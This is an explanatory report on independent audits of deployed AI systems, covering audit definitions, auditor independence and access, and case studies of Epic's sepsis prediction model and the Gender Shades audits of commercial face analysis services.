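# Independent audits of deployed AI systems

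## What counts as an independent audit, and why it is said to be the strongest test

In an independent audit of an AI system, people outside the organisation that built it examine the system. They compare its behaviour with a standard, such as the maker's own accuracy figures, a discrimination law or the needs of a hospital ward, and record what they find. Auditing is long established in finance and food safety but new in AI. In one of the best-known early cases, from 2016, the investigative newsroom ProPublica analysed software from the company Northpointe that scored criminal defendants on how likely they were to reoffend. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini recount in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) that the scores falsely flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders at a higher rate than white defendants.

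Northpointe's software was a *deployed system*, meaning an AI system in use on real people or real work, together with its data, settings and the procedures around it. Most AI testing covers only the model. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a count in which more than 57% of the measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% target the full system. The paper compares this with aircraft certification, where outside auditors follow a traceable procedure under a standard and test at the level where a fault would arise. If a fault would arise between two components, they test the two together. A model that does well in a laboratory can still fail in use, for example because staff ignore its alerts or because the people it scores differ from those in its training data.

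### Audits, benchmarks, red teams and certificates

Definitions of an AI audit vary in strictness. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines one as an independent assessment of an identified target, against stated expectations, with the aim of accountability. Its standard for independence is fairly low, since a team inside the company qualifies if it is separate enough from the engineers. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) requires a structured, independent examination of one specific system, deployed or nearly so, that looks at training data, model behaviour or impacts and ends in documented findings. It excludes investigative journalism, and so presumably ProPublica. That seems too strict, because a reporter who tests a specific system and publishes the method has done an auditor's work.

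People confuse several other exercises with audits. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines a *benchmark* as a standard set of data, tasks and metrics for comparing models with one another and over time. A benchmark doesn't have to test a system that is in use. A *red-team exercise* is a deliberate attack on a system. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that in March 2024 reported on the public comments it had gathered about AI accountability, describes it as outside researchers using adversarial tactics to find vulnerabilities and risks. Companies also run such exercises with their own staff. These exercises can find useful information about how a chatbot fails, but they don't measure how often it fails in ordinary use.

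An *impact assessment* is more open-ended than an audit and considers what consequences a system might have and what trade-offs its makers accepted. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) note in *Outsider Oversight* that the assessed organisation usually carries it out itself. The main AI example of a *management-system certificate* is ISO/IEC 42001, a standard from two international standards bodies. Galdon Clavell and Magaard point out that it certifies an organisation's governance processes and documentation, not the behaviour of its deployed systems. A company can therefore hold the certificate while running a system that no outsider has ever tested.

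An auditor may well use a benchmark or a red-team exercise as part of an audit. The full audit assesses a named system against a stated expectation and produces a finding that others can use to hold the system's owner accountable.

### Who counts as an outsider

Auditors distinguish first, second and third parties to an audit, but people in AI define these terms differently. The first party is uncontroversially the company that evaluates its own product. In the older convention, which Raji and colleagues set out and which the audit vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) shares, the second party is the other side of a contract, typically a customer who inspects a supplier or hires someone to do it. A third party is then an ostensibly independent body that someone, possibly the audited company itself, hires for the audit. Costanza-Chock and colleagues instead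 classify auditors by whether they have a contract with the audited company. Its contractors are second parties, and only people with no contractual tie to it are third parties. Birhane and colleagues use just two categories, "internal" for any auditor with a contract and "external" for any auditor without one.

In 2018 Facebook hired the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility to assess the human rights impact of its entry into Myanmar. Raji and colleagues give this as an example of a third-party audit, though strictly it was an impact assessment. Under the contract rule of Costanza-Chock and colleagues it is second-party, and Birhane and colleagues would have to call it internal. ProPublica's work on Northpointe is also classified inconsistently. It is a model third-party audit under the contract rule and external under the internal/external scheme, but the older convention would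 not ordinarily class it as an audit.

Laws add to the confusion because they tend to call a paid outside auditor "third-party" or "independent". Costanza-Chock and colleagues describe New York City's 2021 law on hiring software as a mandate for third-party audits, while Raji and colleagues list the same law among policies that expect companies to audit themselves. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of very large online platforms by organisations that are "independent from" them, but Birhane and colleagues classify those auditors as "internal". *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) treats the "notified bodies" that EU member states designate to check certain high-risk systems as external. Companies can benefit from this loose usage. The candidate-screening software company pymetrics marketed a study as a "third-party audit" although it had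 funded the study and several of its employees had co-written it, and researchers objected in an open letter.

This report classifies audits by who conducts them and whom they are under contract to. A *self-assessment*, or first-party audit, is an evaluation by the organisation that built or runs the system. A *second-party audit* is an evaluation by outsiders under contract to the developer, the owner or a funder, who usually grants them access. A *third-party audit* is an evaluation by outsiders with no such contract, though a statute or press release may use the term for the other two kinds. The *auditee* is the organisation responsible for the system, and the *commissioner* is whoever orders and pays for the audit.

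These last two can be different bodies. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned the auditing organisation Eticas to audit Robot Laura, a program that predicts which patients in Brazilian hospitals will deteriorate. Galdon Clavell and Magaard, who write for Eticas, call that audit second-party even though the bank did not build the software. The label fits because a funder may also have reasons to want a favourable result.

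### What the auditor can see

Auditors can have different levels of access to a system, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual names for them. With *black-box* access, the auditor can only submit inputs and see outputs. *Grey-box* access adds some intermediate information, such as the probabilities behind an output. *White-box* access lets the auditor inspect the model itself, including its weights (the numbers set by training) and internal activations, and retrain it. The paper adds *outside-the-box* access, which covers documents, source code, training data, details of how the system is used and the developer's own test results. Operating logs and conversations with staff also belong in this category. For a deployed system, they may matter more than the weights, because inspecting a model cannot show whether, for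 example, nurses act on its warnings.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box queries miss unusual failures and can mislead. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends these queries as the necessary minimum, arguing that they give concrete evidence of how the actual system behaves. The two positions are compatible, and how much each further level of access adds is an empirical question.

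### The argument for outsiders

Galdon Clavell and Magaard call second- and third-party audits "arguably the most robust form of AI evaluation". The phrase comes in passing, in a sentence about how few such audits exist in the Global South, and the two authors belong to an organisation that carries them out. It is an assertion to be tested. An argument for it does exist, though, and one can put it together from the wider literature:

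1. The developer has a stake in the result. A bad one can cost sales, delay a release or invite a lawsuit.
2. The developer chooses the tests.
3. The developer decides which results anybody else gets to see.
4. An outsider can be free of all three faults.

Other things being equal, an outsider's finding deserves more belief than the developer's own. A developer can mislead readers without reporting a false number, for example by running twenty tests honestly and publishing only the five best results.

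The first premise has decent support. NTIA observes that organisations may be more forgiving of themselves than outsiders would be, and quotes a commenter who calls self-certification of software "a clear conflict of interest". Raji and colleagues note that Google dismissed researchers from its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models. They also cite reports that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. A stake in the result can also stop an evaluation before it starts. Liz O'Sullivan, then chief executive of the auditing firm Parity, told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that many legal teams feel safer from inquiry if they don't know how much their models discriminate.

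The most systematic evidence on the second and third premises comes from Reuel and colleagues, who compared 186 reports that developers issued when releasing models with 248 later sources, 211 of them wholly from outsiders, on seven topics including bias, privacy and environmental cost. The developers' reporting was sparse, often superficial, and in decline on bias and environmental impact. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and more rigorously. The study examines general-purpose models apart from any particular use, so its findings apply to deployed systems only by analogy. One of its points also supports the other side, since only the developer can say with authority where the training data came from, what the system cost, or under what conditions people moderated its content.

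NTIA considers internal evaluations more mature and robust at present than independent ones, partly because internal evaluators have access to the relevant material. Internal evaluations also sometimes change what a company does. Amazon, for example, abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women, as was widely reported in 2018. The software trade group BSA warned NTIA that requiring companies to publish internal assessments would make them examine themselves less thoroughly. That is plausible, but it also implies that the public would not otherwise see the unflattering parts.

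### Four conditions, and who meets them

The argument therefore holds only if the auditor has no stake in the result, is free to choose the questions, is free to publish, and has enough access to answer those questions. The first three conditions come directly from the premises. The fourth matters because an outsider has to obtain the access that an insider has by default. *Auditor independence* here means freedom to choose what to test, judge the results and publish them without pressure from the auditee or from whoever supplies the money or the access.

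An auditor's competence also matters, and the field has no settled standard for it. Only 7% of the auditors Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed used a standardised framework and tools. But competence matters equally for insiders and outsiders, so it is not a reason to prefer one over the other.

The same survey offers some evidence of how often working auditors meet the four conditions. It was part of a field scan in which the researchers listed 438 people at 189 organisations, received 152 survey responses and interviewed leaders in the field. Ninety of the responses came from the United States. Only 56 respondents had ever taken part in an audit of an AI system, including 12 first-party, 16 second-party and 11 third-party auditors. The percentages that follow therefore come from a small number of people in 2022.

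Second-party auditors tend to have a stake in the result, because they depend on the client for the fee and perhaps for the next contract, and they need the client's permission to publish. Cathy O'Neil, who runs the auditing firm ORCAA, said that she could not demand disclosure because clients "simply won't hire me". When ORCAA audited HireVue, another maker of candidate-screening software, HireVue put the final report behind a nondisclosure agreement, and critics said that the company misrepresented the results. The researchers asked 43 auditors of all types for a link to their process and got four links to actual audit results, although 82% favoured some publication in principle. A contract can also limit what an audit examines. Raji and colleagues report the complaint that HireVue, among others, drew attention to fairness metrics and away from harder questions such as whether the product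 works.

Third-party auditors pick their own questions, and half of those in the survey said that they always disclose their results. Their weak point is access. One journalist told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that the biggest barrier to collecting data from websites was probably legal, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking statute, may make it a crime to breach a site's terms of service. A federal court had ruled that research into algorithmic discrimination does not violate the statute, but the journalist still felt under legal threat. Birhane and colleagues add that auditors without a contract risk corporate retaliation and attacks on their methods. By contrast, every non-AI audit system that Raji and colleagues surveyed gives the auditor some way to get confidential information.

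The survey figures on access do not fit this account neatly. No first-party auditor reported lacking necessary access to data or technical parts of the system, but 58% of second-party auditors and 50% of third-party auditors did. The groups are so small that the gap between those two percentages is about one person, so a contract probably did not reliably secure access. Third-party auditors may also choose systems they can test from outside, and so report missing necessary access less often, but this is a guess because the survey did not cover it.

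An auditor with no contract can still have a stake in the result. A newspaper gains from a scandal, and a campaign group gains from having someone to blame. Because they have an incentive to find fault, a clean result from them is rather persuasive, but a damning one needs to show publicly how it was reached. The journalist in the survey dealt with this by sending the auditee the methodology, data and code before anyone else could complain, because nobody has a stronger motive than the auditee to find mistakes.

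### The quarrel over paid audits

Some critics do not count a paid audit as outside scrutiny. In August 2023 three US advocacy organisations, Accountable Tech, the AI Now Institute and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, wrote that self-regulation would fail to prevent AI harms, and so would any regime that hands key parts of the process to industry. They said this included frameworks that rely on auditing, "especially first-party (internal) or second-party (contracted vendors) auditing". NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), a chapter of the agency's report, quotes the passage. The organisations argued that such audits strengthen the largest companies and weaken the regulators.

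The critics have a case on money and publication, the two conditions where second-party auditors are weakest, but the category is too broad. A contract could guarantee publication, let the auditor choose the tests and route the fee through someone other than the auditee, yet the audit would still be second-party if a funder or the system's owner signed the contract. Raji and colleagues similarly argue that all the labels are uncertain enough that one has to look at the specific arrangements.

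Commenters to NTIA disagreed about what those arrangements should be. Some wanted to use the definition of independence in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which governs financial audits of companies in the United States. Others replied that a formally independent auditor may not be independent in practice, since the people who pay can "capture" it, and the research institute Data & Society asked for other sources of funding. Mozilla warned of "audit-washing", the use of a weak audit to make a system look sound. Business groups such as the Developers Alliance and the Business Roundtable preferred to leave assessment to the companies.

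NTIA recommended mandatory audits for designated high-risk systems but acknowledged a trade-off. Few people are both qualified to audit an AI system and free of ties to the industry, so strict independence rules reduce the supply of auditors and raise the price of audits, while loose rules may make audits less valuable. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) proposes keeping both official audits and audits by researchers and civil society groups, who would watch for false assurances and question the standards that official audits apply. These groups would need the access that third-party auditors often lack.

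## A sepsis predictor whose maker's figures did not hold in a hospital

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. Early treatment with antibiotics and fluids saves lives, but the first signs are vague and doctors sometimes miss them. In 2018 Epic Systems released the Epic Sepsis Model, a program meant to give earlier warning. More than half of US hospitals use Epic's record-keeping software.

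The model is a logistic regression, as Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues explain in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). It multiplies items from a patient's record by fixed weights, adds the results and converts the total into a risk score from 0 to 100. It calculates a new score every 15 or 20 minutes. Staff get an alert when a patient's score reaches a threshold chosen by the hospital. Epic suggests a threshold between 5 and 8.

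Epic developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters from three health organisations that it did not name. By 2021 it had 170 customers for the model, representing hundreds of hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Outsiders had published very little about the model. At least one preprint, *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (2019), had found it moderately accurate in a five-hospital system and better than the warning score already in use there. The researchers who tested the model at the University of Michigan in 2021 overlooked that preprint when they called their study the first independent validation.

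### The Michigan test

Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published the Michigan study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. It covered 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the university's medical centre, between December 2018 and October 2019. The team counted a stay as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if it had a sepsis diagnosis code plus two signs of body-wide inflammation and one of organ dysfunction within six hours. By this definition, 2,552 stays (7%) involved sepsis. The alert threshold was a score of 6.

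The main result was an *area under the curve* (AUC) of 0.63, below the range of 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documentation. The AUC is the probability that the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

The AUC describes how well a model ranks patients across all possible thresholds, but hospital staff use a single threshold, so other measures matter more to them. At Michigan, the model's *sensitivity*, the share of sepsis cases that set off an alert, was 33%. Its *specificity*, the share of patients without sepsis who set off no alert, was 83%. Its *positive predictive value*, the share of alerts that were correct, was 12%.

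The model's specificity was 83%, but only 12% of its alerts were correct, mainly because most hospital stays don't involve sepsis. In 1,000 stays, 70 of them with sepsis, the model would catch 33% of the 70, or about 23, and miss 47. It would also raise a false alarm in 17% of the other 930 stays, or about 158.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 23 | 47 | 70 |
| No sepsis | 158 | 772 | 930 |
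| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

Only 23 of the 181 alerts are correct, or roughly one in eight. Most are false alarms because patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by 13 to one. An alert raises the chance that a patient has sepsis from 7% to about 13%, and the absence of an alert lowers it to just under 6%, so a doctor learns little from either.

The share of correct alerts also depends on how common the disease is. If only 2% of patients had sepsis and the model's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, one alert in 26 would be correct. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that having 60% of alerts correct might be a reasonable balance between useful warnings and *alert fatigue*, the tendency of staff to ignore a system that is usually wrong. To reach 60% while catching the same 23 cases, the model would have to raise about 15 false alarms instead of 158, which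 would require a specificity above 98%.

### Why Epic's figure was higher

Singh gave two reasons in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had counted as sepsis whatever hospitals billed as sepsis, and billing practices vary between hospitals and departments. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. Singh said the model had, in effect, learned to predict which cases clinicians would spot and when, and clinicians miss some cases.

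The AUC can change substantially with the definition of sepsis. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a later version of the model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in the north-eastern United States. On the same patients, the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions they used. They also report that Cull and colleagues, working outside Epic, evaluated the original model in 2023 and got 0.83, the top of Epic's range. That evaluation used a definition based on diagnosis codes, similar to Epic's own.

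Timing matters even more. Kamran and colleagues tested the model again at Michigan Medicine, on 77,582 hospital stays from 2018 to 2020, and varied only which of its scores they counted.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any order suggesting treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

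The middle row is closest to the 2021 study. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered fluids, antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient formally met the criteria. A score that jumps after those orders only confirms what they already suspect. The model also uses antibiotics as an input. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, suspects that such data encode the clinicians' suspicion, "perhaps unintentionally", as she said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’* (2024).

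This probably doesn't explain the whole drop from 0.62 to 0.47, because predicting earlier also means predicting from less data. The researchers built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no clinicians' orders, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If the difficulty of predicting earlier lowered the Epic model's AUC by the same amount, it accounts for more than half of that model's drop.

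Finally, patients differ between hospitals. Lyons and colleagues tested the model on more than 800,000 encounters at nine networked hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists the AUCs, which ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The two lowest were at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once. This may be because sepsis is harder to tell apart from other illness in very sick people. But none of the nine hospitals reached even 0.76, so the mix of patients is unlikely to be the full explanation.

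### A biased test and a test that does not transfer

These causes call for different remedies. A test *fails to transfer* when its result is true in the place where it was measured but false in another. A test is *biased by interest* when a stake in the result led the tester to choose a flattering method from several defensible ones.

Independence helps only with the second. If an honest academic with no ties to Epic had tested the model at whichever of the nine hospitals suited it best and published the AUC of 0.72, a hospital that bought the software because of that figure could still have got 0.54. Testing the system where people will use it would catch a failure to transfer, and the hospital's own staff can run the test. An editorial published alongside the Michigan study argued that health systems must support data scientists who can evaluate such models locally.

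To the extent that the patient mix explains the gap, Epic's figure simply failed to transfer to a hospital with different patients. The definition of sepsis and the timing of the predictions are harder to classify. Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, which every hospital records, and experts still dispute how to define it. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, only that it used a definition of little clinical meaning. Nothing in the published studies shows that Epic knew of a worse result and hid it. But a test that gives the model credit for cases the doctor has already spotted makes the model look better, and Epic had little reason to look for a harsher one. The Michigan researchers did have a reason, since their hospital needed warnings before doctors suspected sepsis themselves. An outsider can correct this sort of error whether or not anybody intended it.

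Outside tests of Epic's other models give only weak evidence about whether the company's testing was biased. Patel and colleagues pooled outside tests of five Epic models and found that the company's figures were clearly too high for three of them, including the sepsis model, which had a pooled AUC of 0.65. For a fourth, which predicts general deterioration, Epic's figure of 0.80 was close to the 0.79 from outside tests. Biased testing would produce high figures, but honest testing would produce much the same pattern, because models with fixed weights usually do worse away from the hospitals where their makers trained them. The sepsis model's pooled AUC is also less reliable than one would expect from 11 sites, because nine of them come from the Lyons study and two from Michigan Medicine over overlapping periods, and the pool leaves out Cull's 0.83.

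### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 findings. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had tested a "hypothetical configuration" without the tuning that should come before real use. It said they had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to flag more possible cases, and that a higher one would have produced fewer false alarms for ordinary doctors and nurses.

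Kamran and colleagues report that Michigan Medicine's operations committee had chosen a threshold of 6 for the hospital's own alerts, which is within Epic's suggested range, so the threshold was not hypothetical. Raising it would cut false alarms, but could only add to the two thirds of sepsis cases that the model already missed, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold. Epic's word "hypothetical" is easier to defend if it refers to the alerts, because the 2021 study left out the hospital stays in which the model could have sent real ones.

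The company also pointed out that the model would likely have identified 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed". That figure is the study's count of sepsis patients whom the model flagged and who had not received timely antibiotics. Epic saw finding such patients as the purpose of the product. The researchers noted that they made up only 7% of the sepsis cases, and the model had raised alerts on 6,971 stays, or about 38 stays for each of these patients. Whether the benefit justifies that many alerts depends on how much staff time and how many unneeded antibiotics the alerts lead to, which neither side measured.

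Epic also rejected the charge of secrecy. Administrators at its customers could see the full formula and its inputs, and customers could read the accuracy figures on a company website. This is a better answer to hospitals than to patients or outside researchers, who are not Epic's customers.

### The revised model

Epic released version 2 of the model in November 2022. It replaced the single formula with an ensemble of decision trees, which each hospital trains on its own past patients. To define sepsis, it replaced billing codes with Sepsis-3, a clinical definition common in research. The changes address much of what outsiders had criticised, though the published accounts don't establish that the criticism caused them.

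*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest outside test so far, covering 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, including Michigan's. Version 2 had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1, which ran silently on the same patients. Epic's own figures for version 2 were 0.83 to 0.86, so this time they held up. The AUCs fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of recognising sepsis. Dutta and colleagues also report no significant loss in performance before treatment, although the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first lactate order.

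Local training seems to have solved part of the transfer problem, but hospitals still differ a good deal. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. At those settings, 13% to 26% of alerts were correct, and Michigan again had the lowest figure. Version 2 also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues had to exclude up to 30% of a site's sepsis cases.

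*Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7 hours before the patient met the new definition, Sepsis-3. At Mass General Brigham, version 2 typically gave its warning only 3.4 hours before that point. Eight written cases are weak evidence for a comparison, but they suggest that even an accurate prediction of Sepsis-3 can come after clinicians would have started treatment.

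### Whether the Michigan study was an audit

The 2021 study meets most of Birhane and colleagues' definition. It tested a named target against a stated expectation, Epic's own accuracy range, and produced a published finding that others could use against the company. The researchers did not work for Epic, but they did work for Michigan Medicine, an Epic customer that ran the alerts and set the threshold. The study is therefore an outside test of Epic's model but closer to a self-assessment of Michigan Medicine's use of it. In the older vocabulary, it is a second-party audit, meaning a customer's inspection of a supplier.

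The team could test the predictor only because its hospital was an Epic customer, which gave the researchers access that most outsiders lack. The hospital's records already contained the predictor's scores and what later happened to each patient, so the team could measure accuracy without Epic's training data.

The study excluded stays with live alerts, so it did not measure whether nurses responded to the alerts or whether patients did better. Those things can matter more than the AUC. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026), which uses records of 85,160 encounters at eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals, shows that when staff have time for only so many alerts, a model with a higher AUC can be less useful to a hospital than one with a lower AUC. Only one study has reported a possible benefit to patients from the Epic model. Cull and colleagues found 44% lower odds of dying in hospital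 from sepsis after the alerts began. Dutta and colleagues distrust the result because the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and a hospital looking for sepsis will record more mild cases, which lowers the death rate even if care does not improve.

The study also could not compel anyone to act on its findings. In August 2025, four years after the study was published, Epic reported that more than 100 health care organisations were still using version 1 of the predictor.

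## Face analysis software tested by outsiders in the United States and India

The Michigan researchers could test Epic's sepsis predictor only because their hospital was a customer. Face analysis software is much easier to access because several companies sell it through an *application programming interface* (API). A developer's program sends a photograph over the internet and gets back an answer, such as "female" or an estimated age, which the developer uses in a product. Anyone with an account can submit photographs, so black-box access is enough to measure how often a service makes mistakes and on whose faces.

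### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that labelled faces as male or female. It included Megvii's service, Face++, because earlier studies had found that face recognition systems tend to work better on people from the region where their makers are based. None of the companies' documentation gave accuracy figures on an existing gender benchmark. The auditors therefore set their own standard, that the software should work about equally well for different groups of people, whereas the Michigan team could check Epic's model against the performance range Epic had reported.

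Overall scores on the usual sets of test faces couldn't show whether face analysis software worked less well on people with darker skin. In one set, Adience, 86% of the people had lighter skin. In another, a US government set called IJB-A, only 4.4% were darker-skinned women, so a service could have got every one of them wrong and still scored 95%.

Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Governments publish these portraits under permissive licences, and the six parliaments had unusually high shares of women. Three people labelled each face by gender and by skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to sort skin into six types. A dermatologist decided the final skin type. The three lightest types counted as "lighter" and the other three as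 "darker". Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the set, darker-skinned men 25%, lighter-skinned women 23% and lighter-skinned men 30%.

The auditors ran the faces through the services in April and May 2017, with these error rates:

| Service | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
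| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |

The study's two best-known figures, 34.7% and 0.8%, come from different companies. The first is IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women, and the second is Face++'s for lighter-skinned men, the highest of the three companies' rates for that group. The gap within IBM's service was slightly wider. It mislabelled about 94 of some 270 darker-skinned women and one of some 385 lighter-skinned men. A customer who saw only the service's overall accuracy of 88% would not have known about this gap.

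The paper's South African figures only add up if the error rate is the share of faces in each group that the service misclassified, which is how the follow-up study defines it. The paper calls its accuracy measure positive predictive value, but that would make the error rate the share of wrong answers among all faces given a particular label.

The portraits from the African parliaments tended to be less sharp and less uniform than the European ones, so bad photographs could have caused some of the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at the South Africans separately, because their portraits were of good quality and included both lighter and darker skin. Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned South African women and no other South Africans. The other two services misclassified about a third of these women. Only 91 of the 437 South Africans had lighter skin,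 so Microsoft's zero error rates are rough estimates, but photograph quality doesn't explain the whole gap.

The audit could not establish why the software made more errors on darker-skinned faces. Buolamwini and Gebru warn that darker skin itself may not be the cause, since it may be correlated with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the companies' training data. Testing this would have required access to the data or the models.

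The paper lists Gebru's employer as Microsoft Research. The audit was third-party for IBM and Megvii, but one of the two auditors worked for Microsoft, the third company audited, which also got the best score. Nothing suggests favouritism, and the method was simple enough for others to repeat.

### The companies' scores a year later

The auditors sent the paper to the three companies in December 2017 with the company names removed, and published it with the names in February 2018. They deliberately named several competitors at once so that each would know customers could see its rivals' scores. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini ran the same faces through the services again in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions by then. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between each service's highest and lowest error rates across the groups.

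| Service | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 | Fall in overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 | 7.7 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 | 8.3 |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 | 5.7 |

The error rate for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that Gender Shades had not named. Amazon's service misclassified 8.7% of all faces and 31.4% of darker-skinned women's faces. For Kairos, a smaller American company, the figures were 6.6% and 22.5%. These error rates were similar to those of the named companies a year earlier.

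This suggests that naming companies works, but it is far from a controlled experiment. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they might have improved just as fast as the named companies from a worse start. The researchers also didn't assign companies to the two groups at random. They picked Amazon after its sales to police became known, and Kairos because it had publicly engaged with Gender Shades, so Kairos had already felt some of the pressure whose effect the comparison was meant to measure. IBM released its new version only 66 days after receiving the paper, so it may have started the work before then.

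Some details do suggest that the audit contributed to the improvement. The improvement was largest for darker-skinned women, the group that the audit had singled out. The gaps also don't seem to close by themselves as the technology matures. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) describes a newly trained open-source classifier whose errors on the parliamentary portraits followed the 2017 pattern more closely than Amazon's and Microsoft's did. The companies also could not have trained on the test set, because the auditors had not yet released it.

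### Amazon's objections

Amazon disputed the results in January 2019. Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at its cloud division, wrote that guessing someone's gender and matching a face to a suspect are different functions, so results for the first don't show how accurate the second is. Buolamwini replied that if a company's software is biased on one face task, it is probably biased on the others too. Wood was right that the audit had not tested matching. But later that year the US standards agency NIST tested many matching programs and found that their accuracy also varied between demographic groups.

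Wood also objected that the auditors had used an outdated version. Amazon had updated the service in November 2018, tested it on more than 12,000 images of men and women from six ethnic groups, and reported no significant difference in accuracy. Buolamwini asked who was in those images and pointed out that customers may keep using old versions. Without the images, nobody outside Amazon could check the company's result, but outsiders could test the new version. In *Two-Face*, Jaiswal, Duggirala and colleagues (2021) ran 597 studio portraits of Americans through it and found it 7.7 percentage points less accurate on Black women than on the groups it served best. The gap was much smaller than in 2018, although the photographs were different.

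Wood's other complaint was about confidence scores. Amazon's software gives each answer a score, and the company advised police to ignore any match below 99% but did not require it. Within days, a sheriff's office in Oregon that used the software told the news site Gizmodo that it set no threshold.

In June 2020 IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition, while Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to US police. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the gender and age features. The 2020 decisions came during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, so the audits were at most one cause among several. But companies could evidently withdraw products as well as correct their error rates, and some critics had objected to the products no matter how accurate they became.

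### Indian faces

A test set of African and European faces gives little evidence of how well software analyses the faces of more than 1.3 billion Indians. In *Cinderella's shoe won't fit Soundarya*, Jain and Parsheera (2021) tested Microsoft, Amazon, Face++ and FaceX, an Indian service, on portraits from the website of India's Election Commission, where candidates must file a photograph along with their age and gender. After removing duplicates and faulty entries, they had portraits of 32,184 people from every state and territory, including 3,524 women and 14 people registered as third gender.

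Face++ labelled 14.68% of the women, about 500 people, as men, and made almost no errors on men. Its error rate for women was 2.5% in the 2018 follow-up to Gender Shades. The gap in error rates between women and men was 9.1 points for FaceX, which has an Indian developer, and 2.1 for Amazon, so an Indian developer did not guarantee good results on Indian women. All four services misclassified the 14 third-gender candidates because the only available labels were "male" and "female".

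Microsoft's service failed to detect a face in 3.2% of the portraits, more than a thousand people. FaceX missed 865 and Amazon missed 0.05%. A missed face may benefit someone walking past a surveillance camera, but it can exclude someone when a welfare office or airport uses face recognition to check identity. Error rates for age ranged from 14.3% to 42.2%, even when estimates within ten years of the true age counted as correct, and the estimates tended to be too low. FaceX had the highest error rate, partly because it returns only one of a few fixed age ranges.

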